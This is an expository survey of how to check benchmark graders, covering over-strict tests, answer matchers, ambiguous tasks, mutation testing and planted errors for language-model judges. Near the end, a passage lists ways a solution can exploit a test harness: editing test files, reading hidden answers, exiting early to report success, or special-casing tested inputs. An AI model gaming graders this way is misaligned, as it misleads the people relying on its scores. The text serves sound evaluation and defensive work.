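Independent solutions are more useful if they differ a lot from one another. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected patches from many models and discarded near-copies by comparing the text of the changed lines. Two of the patches they kept fix a bug in the Redis database, where a script passes a number in scientific notation to a command that expects a plain integer. The patches change different files and have almost no text in common. A test that runs the script and checks the stored value can accept both, but a test that looks for a call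 to a particular helper function may reject one.

Someone still has to verify the independent solutions without using the grader under test, which would reject the correct solutions the tester is looking for. It makes sense to start with the strongest models' failures. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails every one of many trials on a task, the task is more often broken than too hard.

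CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, initially marked some correct answers wrong. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that, before the grading was corrected, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the CORE-Bench team's own agent software and 78% with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The graders accepted a numerical answer if it fell within a range calculated from three runs by the benchmark's builders. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range left no room for tiny rounding differences. Some other tasks had several valid interpretations. The team regraded eight affected tasks by hand and found every answer correct. It also removed one task that nobody could reproduce any more. These changes raised the score with Claude Code to 95%.

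When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and few of them got far enough to run into these faults. So a tester should search for faults again when better models arrive. The team regraded just the failures, and that can only raise a score. To find wrong answers that the grader accepted, a tester would also have to review the passes.

After loosening a test, the tester should rerun the answers that exposed the problem. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in less common languages, reports that the original tests for one task rejected three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 that did what the task required, and that the repaired tests accepted the same patches.

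The tester also needs to rerun some wrong answers, because it is easy to loosen a test too far. Aggarwal and Hu kept a loosened test only if it still failed on the unfixed code, passed on the gold patch and accepted the patches that had passed before. One test that met all three conditions checks where pylint stores its data. The issue asks for a standard data directory under the user's home, but the loosened test would also accept the temporary folder /tmp/pylint.

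### Generated tests and many correct patches

Coding agents often write their own tests to decide whether a patch works. Lu and colleagues measured how well these tests distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. Their benchmark has 619 tasks in ten programming languages, averaging about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches each. For each task, an agent writes a set of tests without seeing these patches. The benchmark then runs the tests on the original code, the reference patch and every collected patch.

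GPT-5.6 Sol did best of 12 agents. On 59.29% of tasks, its tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference patch, which is all the usual check requires. They also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one on only 57 of the 619 tasks (9.21%).

Getting every verdict right on a task is a demanding standard, since one mistake among more than a hundred patches fails it. Average error rates better show how the tests perform on a typical patch. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.57% of incorrect patches but accepted only 50.20% of correct ones, for a Youden's index of about 0.39. An agent that used these tests to filter patches would discard about half of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests accepted 76.47% of correct patches and rejected 74.12% of incorrect ones, for an index of about 0.51, yet they got every verdict right on only 5.49% of tasks.

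Two features of the benchmark limit what we can conclude from these figures. Lu and colleagues removed tasks on which most agents could easily write a test that passed the usual check, so the remaining tasks are harder than average. They also label a patch as correct if it passes the official tests. They had a language model screen those tests for over-strictness and then reviewed the results by hand, but if they missed an over-strict test, the valid patches it rejects count as incorrect. The benchmark is therefore a poor way to find faults in the official tests.

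Adding tests to an existing benchmark carries the same risk. Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because the tests depended on details of the gold patch.

### Equivalent answers in mathematics

Answer matchers can be too strict even when a task has only one correct answer, because people and models can write that answer in many ways. A matcher built from fixed rules may treat "180 minutes" and "3 hours" as different answers, or do the same with angles of 0.5π and 90°.

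*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used matchers on answers by a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they also rejected about 14% of the correct answers, and up to 22% on Skywork-OR1, a harder set of problems. GPT-4o judged which answers were correct, and its labels agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000.

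One of the matchers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder problems that only those models can solve, whose answers are harder to match. A matcher that works well on a weak model's answers may therefore do worse later, as CORE-Bench's graders did.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers by a smaller DeepSeek model that a matcher called Prime Verifier had marked as wrong. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. The most common cause of false rejection was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

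The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, while the 14% is a share of the correct answers, so only the 14% can be used to calculate the matcher's sensitivity. The first figure can be much higher than the second for the same matcher. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct. A matcher that rejects 14% of the correct answers and all of the wrong ones rejects 112 correct answers and 200 wrong ones. So 36% of its rejections are mistaken, even though it accepts 86% of the correct answers.

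A tester can look for these faults before any model has produced an answer. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, for example by adding a space or writing a fraction with a different command in LaTeX, the standard notation for typing mathematics. The table gives the share of rewritten answers that each of four matchers accepted, counting only the forms that the matcher claims to handle.

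| Matcher | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math string comparison | 95.2% | spacing and punctuation |
| Text, number and algebra in turn | 87.3% | errors in parsing the answer |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | spacing and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | spacing and punctuation |

Spacing and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default LaTeX setting. Both Math-Verify settings accepted "\frac{1}{2}" and rejected the same expression with a full stop after it. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers, so a published score means little unless the paper names the matcher and its settings. Xin's figures don't predict how many real answers a matcher will reject, because models don't use all these forms equally often. Many of the faults are easy to fix once found.

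Xin's rewrites change the form of an answer one step at a time, but real answers can also differ in structure. The answer to one problem in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) is ten numbers. A model gave the right numbers in two boxed groups instead of one list, and Math-Verify rejected them. A set of known-good answers should include real model answers like this one.

Some programming contest problems have more than one correct output, so comparing a program's output with the reference can reject a correct program. *CodeContests+* (2025) uses a language model to look for signs of this in the problem statement, such as permission to print any valid solution. The model also writes a *checker*, a program that tests whether an output meets the problem's conditions. *ScaleBox* (2026) saves time by running such a checker only when the output doesn't match the reference exactly.

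Huang and colleagues tried a similar arrangement for mathematics, in which a language model reviewed the answers the matcher had rejected. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points, while more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. Any second check can also accept wrong answers, so it needs its own known-bad examples.

### Tasks with more than one reasonable reading

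Unlike the tasks discussed so far, some have requirements that competent readers can't agree on. One of Lu and colleagues' tasks is to make the web server Caddy accept several network addresses in one setting. The official tests check the order of the addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests didn't check the order but required an error message when the setting was empty. The issue mentions neither requirement. By the official labels, the generated tests were too lenient about the order and too strict about the empty setting, but someone who had only read the issue could defend either choice.

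The surrounding code can sometimes settle the question, for instance if the project always handles empty settings the same way. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the code for this reason. Aggarwal and Hu's judges saw only the description and the tests, and their scores on a four-point strictness scale differed by two or more points on 11% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

In other cases, people disagree about what the task is for. Anthropic describes a τ²-bench flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader failed the model, although the customer got a better result than under the reference solution. That was a false rejection if the task tests how well the model serves the customer, but not if it tests whether the model follows the airline's intentions.

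The same difficulty arises when testers check a language-model judge against human ratings. They usually combine several people's ratings into one "gold" label and count the judge as wrong when it disagrees with that label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an ambiguous item can have several correct ratings. Testers who use a single label then count the judge as wrong even when it chose a rating that some of the human raters also chose.

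It is usually best to rewrite the task so that it states what the grader requires. For Caddy, one sentence about the order of the addresses would be enough. Old and new scores are then no longer comparable, and a very detailed description may give away part of the solution. If the task has to remain open-ended, the grader should accept correct answers under every reasonable reading, which may mean replacing a fixed answer with a set of conditions.

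Some items will remain in dispute. The tester can reasonably leave them out of the grader's error rates and report them separately, as Xin does with answer forms outside a matcher's stated scope. If those items still count towards a benchmark score, the tester can calculate the score under each reading. If the order of two models changes with the reading, the scores don't show which model is better.

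## Mutation testing of test suites

Giving a grader correct answers that differ from the reference shows whether it is too strict. To find out whether it is too lenient, a tester needs wrong answers, preferably ones harder to spot than an empty attempt. Mutation testing makes them by planting one small fault in each copy of a correct program. The tests *kill* a faulty copy, or mutant, if any test fails on it. If every test passes, the mutant has *survived*, and a person can read it to see what the tests don't check.

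DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed mutation testing in 1978, in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. It relies on two assumptions. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so a typical bug is a small departure from a correct version. The *coupling effect* is that tests which catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. If both are true, a few kinds of small change can represent the many ways a program can be wrong.

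### A worked example

Suppose a program should accept anyone aged 18 or over, and the correct version checks "age >= 18". Its two tests check that it rejects a 10-year-old and accepts a 30-year-old. A mutation tool creates altered versions of the program, called *mutants*, by applying fixed rules called *operators*, such as swapping one comparison sign for another or adding 1 to a number. The table shows how three mutants treat the two tested ages and an 18-year-old.

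| Program | Age 10 | Age 30 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| age >= 18 (correct) | reject | accept | accept |
| age > 18 | reject | accept | reject |
| age < 18 | accept | reject | reject |
| age >= 19 | reject | accept | reject |

The two tests kill only "age < 18", so the mutation score is one in three, or 33%. A coverage tool, which measures how much of the code the tests run, would report 100%, because the tests run the program's only line. Both surviving mutants wrongly reject an 18-year-old, so a third test at age 18 kills them and raises the mutation score to 100%.

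That score applies only to these three mutants. Another mutant, "age >= 17", would pass all three tests, so the suite needs a fourth test, at age 17, to kill it. A mutation score therefore means little unless the tester also reports which mutation operators produced the mutants.

Mutants can also help decide how many tests a grader needs. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (Challen and Nordick, 2025) describes Questioner, a tool that grades students' programs by comparing them with a reference solution on random inputs. In one exercise, the program must check whether three whole numbers are in strictly increasing order. Questioner made nine mutants of the reference solution and needed 21 random inputs to catch them all. In another, the program must recognise only the numbers 88 and 888. Random inputs almost never include either number, so several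 mutants survive unless the exercise's author adds both.

### What counts towards the score

Only valid mutants count towards the mutation score. A mutant that doesn't compile is invalid because it fails no matter how weak the tests are. Suppose a tool makes 20 mutants, 10 of them don't compile, and the tests kill 5 of the other 10. The score is 50%, but counting the compilation failures as kills would raise it to 75%.

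Timeouts are harder to classify, since a planted fault can make a program loop forever. Questioner treats a timeout as a kill. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026), an audit of tests for hardware designs, instead reruns the mutant with more time and counts a second timeout against the tests. Bhadra found that a slow mutant may time out when many others run on the same computer, yet survive when run alone. Running mutants in parallel can therefore inflate the score.

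A mutation score measures a test suite's specificity on mutants, which is the share of these bad outputs that the tests reject. Specificity depends on which bad outputs the grader sees, and a model's mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than the mutants. A tester therefore can't expect to recover a model's true pass rate by putting a mutation score into the formula for the observed pass rate.

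### Equivalent mutants

Some mutants are still correct. If ages are whole numbers, "age > 17" accepts the same people as "age >= 18", so no test can tell the two apart, though a test at 17.5 can if the program also takes fractions. Challen and Nordick give the example of finding the largest number in a list, where replacing ">" with ">=" doesn't change the result. These equivalent mutants lower the score of a good test suite, so the tester should leave them out.

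No tool can identify every equivalent mutant. For any program P, there is a second program that runs P and then returns 0, and a mutant of that second program that runs P and then returns 1. If P finishes, the second program and its mutant return different numbers. If P runs forever, neither returns anything, so they are equivalent. A tool that always recognised equivalent mutants could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

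Many individual cases are still easy to settle. Bhadra points to MCY, a tool for testing circuits, which discards a mutant if it can prove that the mutant behaves exactly like the original. A tester can also prove that a mutant is not equivalent by finding an input on which it and the original give different results. Failing to find such an input does not prove that the two are equivalent, because it may be rare.

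When nobody can tell whether a surviving mutant is a real fault or an equivalent mutant, the score is uncertain, and reporting a range is more honest. If the tests kill 90 of 100 valid mutants and the other 10 are unclassified, the score is between 90% (if all 10 are real faults) and 100% (if all 10 are equivalent).

### Whether mutants can stand in for real bugs

The best-known test of the method is *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014), which used 357 real bugs from five Java programs. Test suites that killed more mutants tended to catch more real bugs, even when the suites covered the same amount of code. For 73% of the bugs, tests that exposed the bug also killed mutants that the other tests had missed, as the coupling effect predicts. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger mutation operators to show this link,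 and the remaining 17% had no such link to mutants.

Part of the correlation between mutation scores and real bug detection comes from the size of the test suites, since a larger suite tends to kill more mutants and catch more bugs. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, found only weak correlations after controlling for size. However, the suites with the highest mutation scores still caught significantly more real bugs than random suites of the same size. So killing more mutants is a good way to improve a test suite, but the suite's score is a poor predictor of how many real bugs it will catch.

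Both studies used bugs written by people. Kadir (2026), in *EduPluginBench*, tested a set of checks for AI-written plug-ins for educational software. On 1,440 mutants, the full set caught 74.7 percentage points more than a subset made up of functional tests, security scans and dependency rules, and it rejected none of 120 correct plug-ins. Kadir also ran a generic security scanner on code from before and after 16 real security fixes in Moodle, a widely used learning platform. The scanner flagged none of the 16 vulnerable versions. It was only one part of the system, so the full set of checks might still have caught them, but no evidence from real vulnerabilities yet supports the strong result on mutants.

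Kadir also had two coding models write 600 plug-ins and ran the same checks on them. Half of the outputs couldn't be parsed and none passed the first stage, so the later checks had nothing to grade. Mutation testing assumes that programmers are competent enough to write nearly correct code, and these models were not. This matters less because graders rarely fail to reject code that doesn't run. Stronger models mostly write code that runs and is nearly right, which is much closer to a mutant.

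### GateTruth's audit of hardware tests

Engineers design digital circuits by writing code in languages such as Verilog. RTLLM v2.0 is a benchmark of 50 such designs, including adders, counters and traffic-light controllers. A model writes the code for each circuit from a description, and a *testbench* simulates the circuit and checks its outputs. Bhadra couldn't find any benchmark of this kind that reported a mutation score for its testbenches.

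Before making any mutants, Bhadra ran each reference design against its own testbench. Four of the 50 failed. Two used features that the simulator doesn't support, and a third had a testbench that reads a signal at the same instant the circuit changes it, so the result depends on the simulator. The fourth, a division circuit, gave wrong answers. For 123 divided by 123, the testbench expected 0001 in hexadecimal and the reference returned 6400. Mutating these designs would have been pointless because their mutants would have failed regardless of the planted fault.

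The other 46 designs produced 775 mutants, and the testbenches killed 440 of them (56.8%). The median design scored 74.0%. Bhadra had set a floor of 95%; 33 of the 46 designs (72%) fell below it, and the remaining 13 scored 100%.

Three designs scored 0%. The testbench for an 8-bit adder accepted its only mutant, which inverted the sum. One mutant is a small sample, but a testbench that accepts an inverted sum isn't checking addition. A square-wave generator had six mutants, two of which inverted an output, and all six survived. A circuit for detecting signal changes had ten mutants, but the same operator made all of them by having a register keep its old value instead of taking a new one, so its 0% reflects a single gap in the testbench.

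Bhadra didn't remove equivalent mutants, so some of the 320 survivors may be correct designs. Almost the same operators produced 1,149 valid mutants from GateTruth's own suite of designs, and only 44 survived, so at most 3.8% were equivalent. If RTLLM has a similar share of equivalent mutants, they can explain only a small part of the 41% that survived there.

The 72% figure is less robust. One surviving mutant puts any design with fewer than 20 mutants below the 95% floor, and the median design had between 10 and 11, so a single equivalent mutant could make a good testbench fail. Scores well below the floor are harder to dismiss, and 23 of the 46 designs scored under 75%. The median score was 61.4% in the third of designs with the most mutants and 100% in the third with the fewest, so small samples don't explain the low scores.

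The testbenches' overall score also depends on the tool's mix of mutation operators. The testbenches missed 80% of the mutants that inverted a bitwise operation, but only 12% of those made by one of the operators that invert an output. Nearly half of the mutants (367) came from the operator that makes a register keep its old value.

### How GateTruth's own result fell from 60 to 46

GateTruth also includes its own benchmark of 60 tasks in which a model writes a circuit from a description. An early version of the paper reported that all 60 testbenches scored at least 95%. After two corrections, 46 of the 60 did.

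The first correction concerned equivalent mutants. For 12 of the tasks, the mutation tool had an exclusion list, 72 mutants in total, that Bhadra had judged equivalent from reading the code. Bhadra later ran all 72 against the testbenches, which killed 36. A test can't kill an equivalent mutant, so at least half of the exclusions were wrong. The other 36 survived, but this didn't show that they were equivalent. Bhadra removed the list, and the number of testbenches above the floor fell to 49.

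The second correction changed what counted as a kill. Some tasks come with formal properties, which are rules about the circuit that a separate tool checks mathematically. The original score counted a mutant as killed if the testbench caught it, if a formal property caught it, or if it didn't compile. Only the first is evidence about the testbench. Three testbenches had reached 100% with formal properties and scored between 86.7% and 94.4% without them, which left 46 above the floor.

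An outside review also found a bug that could make every mutant look caught. The tool never checked that the unmodified reference passed before testing the mutants. If the hidden tests were missing, every mutant failed with the same setup error, and the tool recorded each failure as a kill. Bhadra reproduced the bug on one task with no hidden tests installed, and the tool reported killing all 11 mutants. The repaired version runs the reference first and stops if the reference fails.

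Bhadra had tried the tool on a testbench that accepts everything, and the testbench correctly scored 0%. That test couldn't reveal the missing check, because the bug appears only when the testbench rejects everything. A grader that rejects every output gets a perfect mutation score, so the score is meaningless until the reference has passed under the same conditions.

### Tests tuned to pass the mutation check

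A mutation score becomes harder to interpret once people start trying to raise it. Bhadra checked the history of all 60 testbenches and found ten that someone had changed after seeing their mutation results. Before the changes, their median score was 77.5%, close to RTLLM's 74.0%. The changes brought all ten up to the minimum score, but some of them added mutants to the exclusion list. Under the corrected rules, only three of the ten score 95% or more, compared with 43 of the 50 testbenches that nobody had changed in response to a mutation score.

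This also makes it unfair to compare GateTruth's suite directly with RTLLM. RTLLM's developers had never seen the mutation check, while most of GateTruth's testbenches came from a project that already required a score of 95%. Bhadra acknowledges this and treats the 43 unchanged testbenches as the cleanest comparison within the suite.

Mutation testing is meant to find gaps in a test suite, so it is legitimate to add a test because a mutant survived. But once the tests have changed, the score on the same mutants no longer estimates how well the suite will detect new faults. It would be better to set some mutants aside at the start, ideally ones made by different mutation operators, and use them only for the final score.

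### Mutants written by language models

Operators make the same kinds of change to every program and know nothing about the task. A language model can read the task and write a mistake that a developer might plausibly make. Yu and colleagues used such mutants in SWE-ABS to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Their system first has GPT-5 write additional tests, including some for lines of code that the existing tests don't run. It then goes through four steps:

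1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes up to two patches that are wrong but pass those tests.
2. Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the gold patch.
3. If a mutant voted wrong passes all the tests so far, GPT-5 writes a new test that the gold patch passes and the mutant fails.
4. If a mutant voted equivalent fails a test, GPT-5 loosens that test.

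For example, the fix for one issue must make the astronomy package Astropy ignore capitalisation when it reads a certain kind of file, in which "NO" marks a missing value. The mutant recognises "NO" and "no" but not "No". The tests used only the first two spellings, so the mutant passed.

The vote is needed because the model's patch doesn't always contain the mistake the model described. In a task from the plotting package Matplotlib, GPT-5 described a mistake in how its patch would draw grid lines, but the patch it wrote differed from the gold patch only by a missing comment. On a random sample of 100 mutants, the vote agreed with human judgment 98% of the time.

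The fourth step makes use of equivalent mutants, which are usually a nuisance. A mutant that is still correct is a known-good example, so a test that rejects it is too strict. A single run of mutation testing can therefore check for both false acceptances and false rejections, provided the mutants are labeled correctly.

The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that the original tests had accepted. Two of the researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, such as patches that handled the main case but missed a related one.

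Yu and colleagues had to inspect all 500 tasks by hand to find the 53 whose new tests depended on details of the gold patch. In one, the testing tool pytest crashes when it tries to display a certain kind of value. The gold patch displays a shortened version of at most 42 characters, and a generated test required that limit, although the issue doesn't mention one. A patch that stopped the crash but displayed more text would have failed. The team corrected the tests for all 53 tasks before counting the 2,184 rejections. Excluding those tasks leaves 1,683 rejections. Without the inspection, the stronger tests would have wrongly rejected patches on about a tenth of the benchmark's tasks.

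The mutants account for only about a fifth of the strengthened tasks. The additional tests that GPT-5 wrote at the start, before any work on coverage or mutants, rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 190 tasks. Targeting uncovered lines raised that to 198 tasks, and adding the mutants raised it to 251. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write tests for the same benchmark without mutants, and those tests rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches. But UTBoost used the older GPT-4o, so the difference isn't due to mutants alone.

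GPT-5 revised each of its mutants until it passed the original tests, so those tests score zero on these mutants by design. The mutants are good for finding gaps in the tests, but they can't be used to measure how often the tests catch a typical mistake.

### Changing the requirements to make mutants

In *Lolbench*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) made mutants by changing the task description first. Their benchmark has 100 tasks in which an agent must implement a long design proposal in a large software project. A language model alters one section of the proposal and then changes the reference solution to match. The resulting program works but does something the real proposal doesn't ask for.

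The 1,688 retained mutants alter the proposals in three ways. Of these, 1,205 get a requirement wrong, for example by using the wrong default value or limit. Another 325 change how the program works, for example by calling the old code instead of the new. The remaining 158 leave out a feature.

Each mutant had to pass the project's regression tests, so it couldn't break anything that worked before. It also had to come with a specific situation in which it would behave differently from the reference. The second requirement is a sensible way to deal with equivalent mutants, because a reviewer can check one case instead of reasoning about every possible input.

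The original tests killed 1,031 of the mutants (61.08%). Peng and colleagues then had coding agents write 622 tests for the surviving mutants and 132 for code that the original tests didn't run. The combined tests killed 1,620 mutants (95.97%).

The old tests, written without knowledge of the mutants, caught 61.08% of them. The agents had seen these same mutants when they wrote the new tests, so the 95.97% mainly shows that they could write a working test for about 90% of the survivors. The new tests probably catch more unseen faults than the old ones, but measuring how many more would require a fresh set of mutants.

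Peng and colleagues also tried to avoid over-strict tests. Each new test had to check behaviour that the proposal asks for, using only the program's public features. They rejected tests that relied on internal functions or on new names that don't appear in the proposal. These rules would have excluded tests like the one in SWE-bench Verified that imports the function get_annotation. They should reduce false rejections, but measuring by how much would require running the tests on correct solutions from people or models who haven't seen the reference.

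### Mutating outputs instead of programs

When a grader checks a program's output against a set of conditions, a tester can plant faults in the output itself. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) did this for formal specifications, which are mathematical statements of what a program's output must satisfy. One of its 1,006 problems asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number isn't there. The specification didn't require each position to be −1 or a non-negative number, so it accepted the output [−9, −8]. Adding two conditions fixed it.

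Xie and colleagues got wrong outputs from faulty programs written by a language model, mutants from an ordinary mutation tool, and direct changes to correct outputs. They kept a faulty program from the language model only if it passed some of the normal tests and failed others, which excluded programs that were completely broken or possibly correct. The median problem had 2,610 wrong outputs. Testing with the wrong outputs revealed 60 specifications that accepted at least one of them, even though people had already reviewed the specifications. The same idea applies to scientific results and to prose with planted errors.

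### Faults that mutation testing misses

Mutation testing shows only whether a test suite catches the kinds of fault that someone has planted. An operator that changes comparison signs won't show whether the tests catch a missing permission check or two processes writing to the same file at once. Language models can plant a wider range of faults, but they may miss the same cases as the model that wrote the tests. Using a different model for each job helps, as does including real mistakes from earlier models alongside the mutants.

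Mutants also stay close to the reference solution, while a wrong answer can take a different approach. In the age example, a program that accepts only people aged exactly 18 or 30 would pass the tests at 10, 18 and 30, even though those tests kill all three mutants in the table. No small change to "age >= 18" would produce such a program, but a model that had seen the tests could easily write it. Challen and Nordick describe a similar case, a function that correctly adds 1 to every number except 960,950. They are not worried about it because a student who can write that has clearly learned how to add 1, but someone who relies on the program for real work would have reason to worry.

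Ordinary mutation testing also doesn't cover attacks on the *harness*, the software that runs the tests and records the result. The mutation operators change the solution's logic, but they don't edit the test files, read the hidden answers or make the program stop early and report success. Tests with a mutation score of 100% can still be open to all of these exploits, and finding them requires a deliberate search.

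A mutation score also doesn't measure false rejections. A grader that accepts only an exact copy of the reference would get a perfect score while rejecting every other correct program. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests in SWEPATCHTEST had a milder form of this problem. A mutation score should therefore appear next to the share of correct alternative solutions that the tests accept. Bhadra had no such solutions for RTLLM, so couldn't measure its false rejections.

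Finally, mutation testing needs a correct reference program. If the reference has a mistake that the tests don't detect, its mutants contain the same mistake, and killing them doesn't reveal it. Some benchmarks don't publish a reference. NVIDIA withholds the solutions to its CVDP hardware benchmark to keep them out of training data. Bhadra looked through 302 of the benchmark's public tasks and found no reference design to mutate, so outsiders currently can't check those tests this way.

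## Planted errors for language-model judges and reward models

Mutation testing also works for graders that read prose, such as language-model judges and reward models. The tester plants one error in a good answer and checks whether the grade gets worse.

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early collection of planted errors for testing language-model judges. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers and planted errors in them, and people vetted the results. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 contain an error and 516 contain only a harmless change. The best judges of the time missed more than half of the errors on average.

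### Planting one error

Suppose the question is why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. A correct answer is "At 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C instead of 100 °C, because the air pressure is lower, so pasta takes longer." The table shows four ways to edit this answer.

| Edit | Change to the answer | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | "about 70 °C" | fall |
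| Logical error | "because the air is colder" | fall |
| Omission | leave out the air pressure | fall |
| Harmless rewording | put the conclusion first | stay the same |

The tester first verifies that the original is correct, then makes a single edit to introduce an error. Someone has to confirm that the edited version is wrong and that the error matters. The grader then scores each version separately, with no label showing which one contains the error.

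In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 13 types of error in medical answers, such as wrong doses and missed contraindications. Two models decided which types could apply to an answer, and another model inserted the error. A program checked that nothing else had changed, and a further model checked that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, then examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

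Farrow and colleagues did not verify that the original answers were free of errors. This matters more for measuring sensitivity, where a grader may be right to reject a flawed original, than for comparing two versions, where any existing mistake appears in both.

### Pairwise accuracy

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the grader scores the original above the faulty copy, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a grader scores the original higher in 45 of 100 pairs, gives both the same score in 40, and scores the faulty copy higher in 15. Its accuracy is (45 + 20) / 100, or 65%. The chance level is 50%, which is also the accuracy of a grader that gives every answer the same mark. Some papers count ties as failures. The accuracy in this example would then be 45%, and a grader that gives every answer the same mark would score zero.

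A grader can have perfect pairwise accuracy and still accept every faulty answer. If it gives each original 9 out of 10 and each faulty copy 8, it always ranks the original higher, but both pass if the pass mark is 7. For a grader that accepts or rejects answers, the tester can instead calculate Youden's index on the matched pairs. Ghafouri (2026) calls this measure *paired discrimination* in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*

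### Confirming that the error is real

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes how a faulty set of examples produced a convincing false result. When choosing between correct and wrong answers written by a model, one judge was right about 64% of the time in Turkish, compared with 96% on an English benchmark. The gap remained when Ballı increased the sample from 50 items to 500.

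Reading the answers showed that the gap came from a setting that limited each response to five tokens (short pieces of text). That was enough for a judge to answer "A" or "B", but it cut off the wrong answers after a few words. The gap disappeared once Ballı raised the limit, so the larger sample had only made a false result look more certain.

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each source before calculating anything. When a fixed rule plants the error, for example by changing a number, software can also compare each copy with its original. In a trial with 50 sentences, this comparison caught all 20 cases where Ballı had made the program skip the edit. However, the comparison can't show whether a change introduced an error. A changed answer that is still correct is the prose version of an equivalent mutant and belongs with the harmless edits.

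### Edits that should not change the verdict

Testers also check that a judge's verdict stays the same after harmless edits, which change an answer's length, order, wording or layout but keep its meaning. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that runs such tests alongside planted errors. The package can add blank lines, paraphrase an answer, or make it longer or shorter. The four judges tested had their lowest average scores on layout changes on every benchmark but one. This result is preliminary because the tests used only ten items for most of the benchmarks.

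Reward models have the same weakness. *reWordBench* (2025) altered test inputs in ways that should not have affected which of two answers was better. Leading reward models became much less accurate, and some scored well below chance.

It is hard to make an answer longer without changing what it claims. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model pad sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which adds the claim that something is widely known. Human annotators judged that 67.4% of the first 46 padded sentences had changed in meaning. A filter for such phrases reduced this to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed too often about the longer versions, so the researchers dropped them.

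Whether an edit is harmless also depends on what the judge is meant to reward. *BabelJudge* (2026) repeats sentences and treats the longer answer as worse. Dev and colleagues add explanation and expect the score to stay the same. Either choice is reasonable, but the tester has to make it before seeing the scores.

### Why a judge needs both tests

Judges need to be tested on both planted errors and harmless edits, because a judge that rejects everything or accepts everything will get one of the two completely right. Llama 3 70B came close to rejecting everything in the tests by Doddapaneni and colleagues. When it had a reference answer to compare with, it gave full marks to only 1% to 5% of faulty answers, depending on the kind of task, while GPT-4 Turbo gave full marks to between 4% and 49%. But Llama also gave full marks to just 13% of the harmlessly edited answers, compared with 63% for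 GPT-4 Turbo, so it looked better at finding errors mainly because it rarely gave full marks to anything.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite problem in seven judges that had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. They set each judge's cut-off so that its verdict rarely changed after a harmless edit. On average, the judges changed their verdict after only 31.9% of edits that made a claim too broad or too strong. Removing a cautious word such as "may" changed the verdict 21% of the time. Testing only harmless edits would have missed this weakness, because the judges kept the same verdict after an average of 94.5% of them.

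### How often graders catch planted errors

Farrow and colleagues tested HealthBench, a benchmark where a model grades medical answers against criteria written by clinicians, on pairs of original answers and versions with planted errors. Pairwise accuracy was 59.9%, and the most common result was a tie. The original scored higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Dosage errors were among the least often detected, even though the clinicians agreed that they mattered.

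The rubrics seem to be the main cause of the ties, which were still the most common result when two other models did the grading. A rubric can require an answer to recommend a drug, but its author can't list every wrong dose a model might give. Farrow and colleagues then tried a fact-checker that searches for evidence on each claim. On 380 tied pairs, it flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified the original answers.

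Newer models still have this problem. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) used seven graders, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on seven faulty copies of an earthquake project. The unchanged project scored 95%. The only error that lowered the mark substantially was a script that made up random numbers and presented them as official data. The other errors included a headline that misstated the main finding and a test that checked nothing. The study used only one project for this test, and some of the errors, such as a broken cross-reference, deserved only a small penalty.

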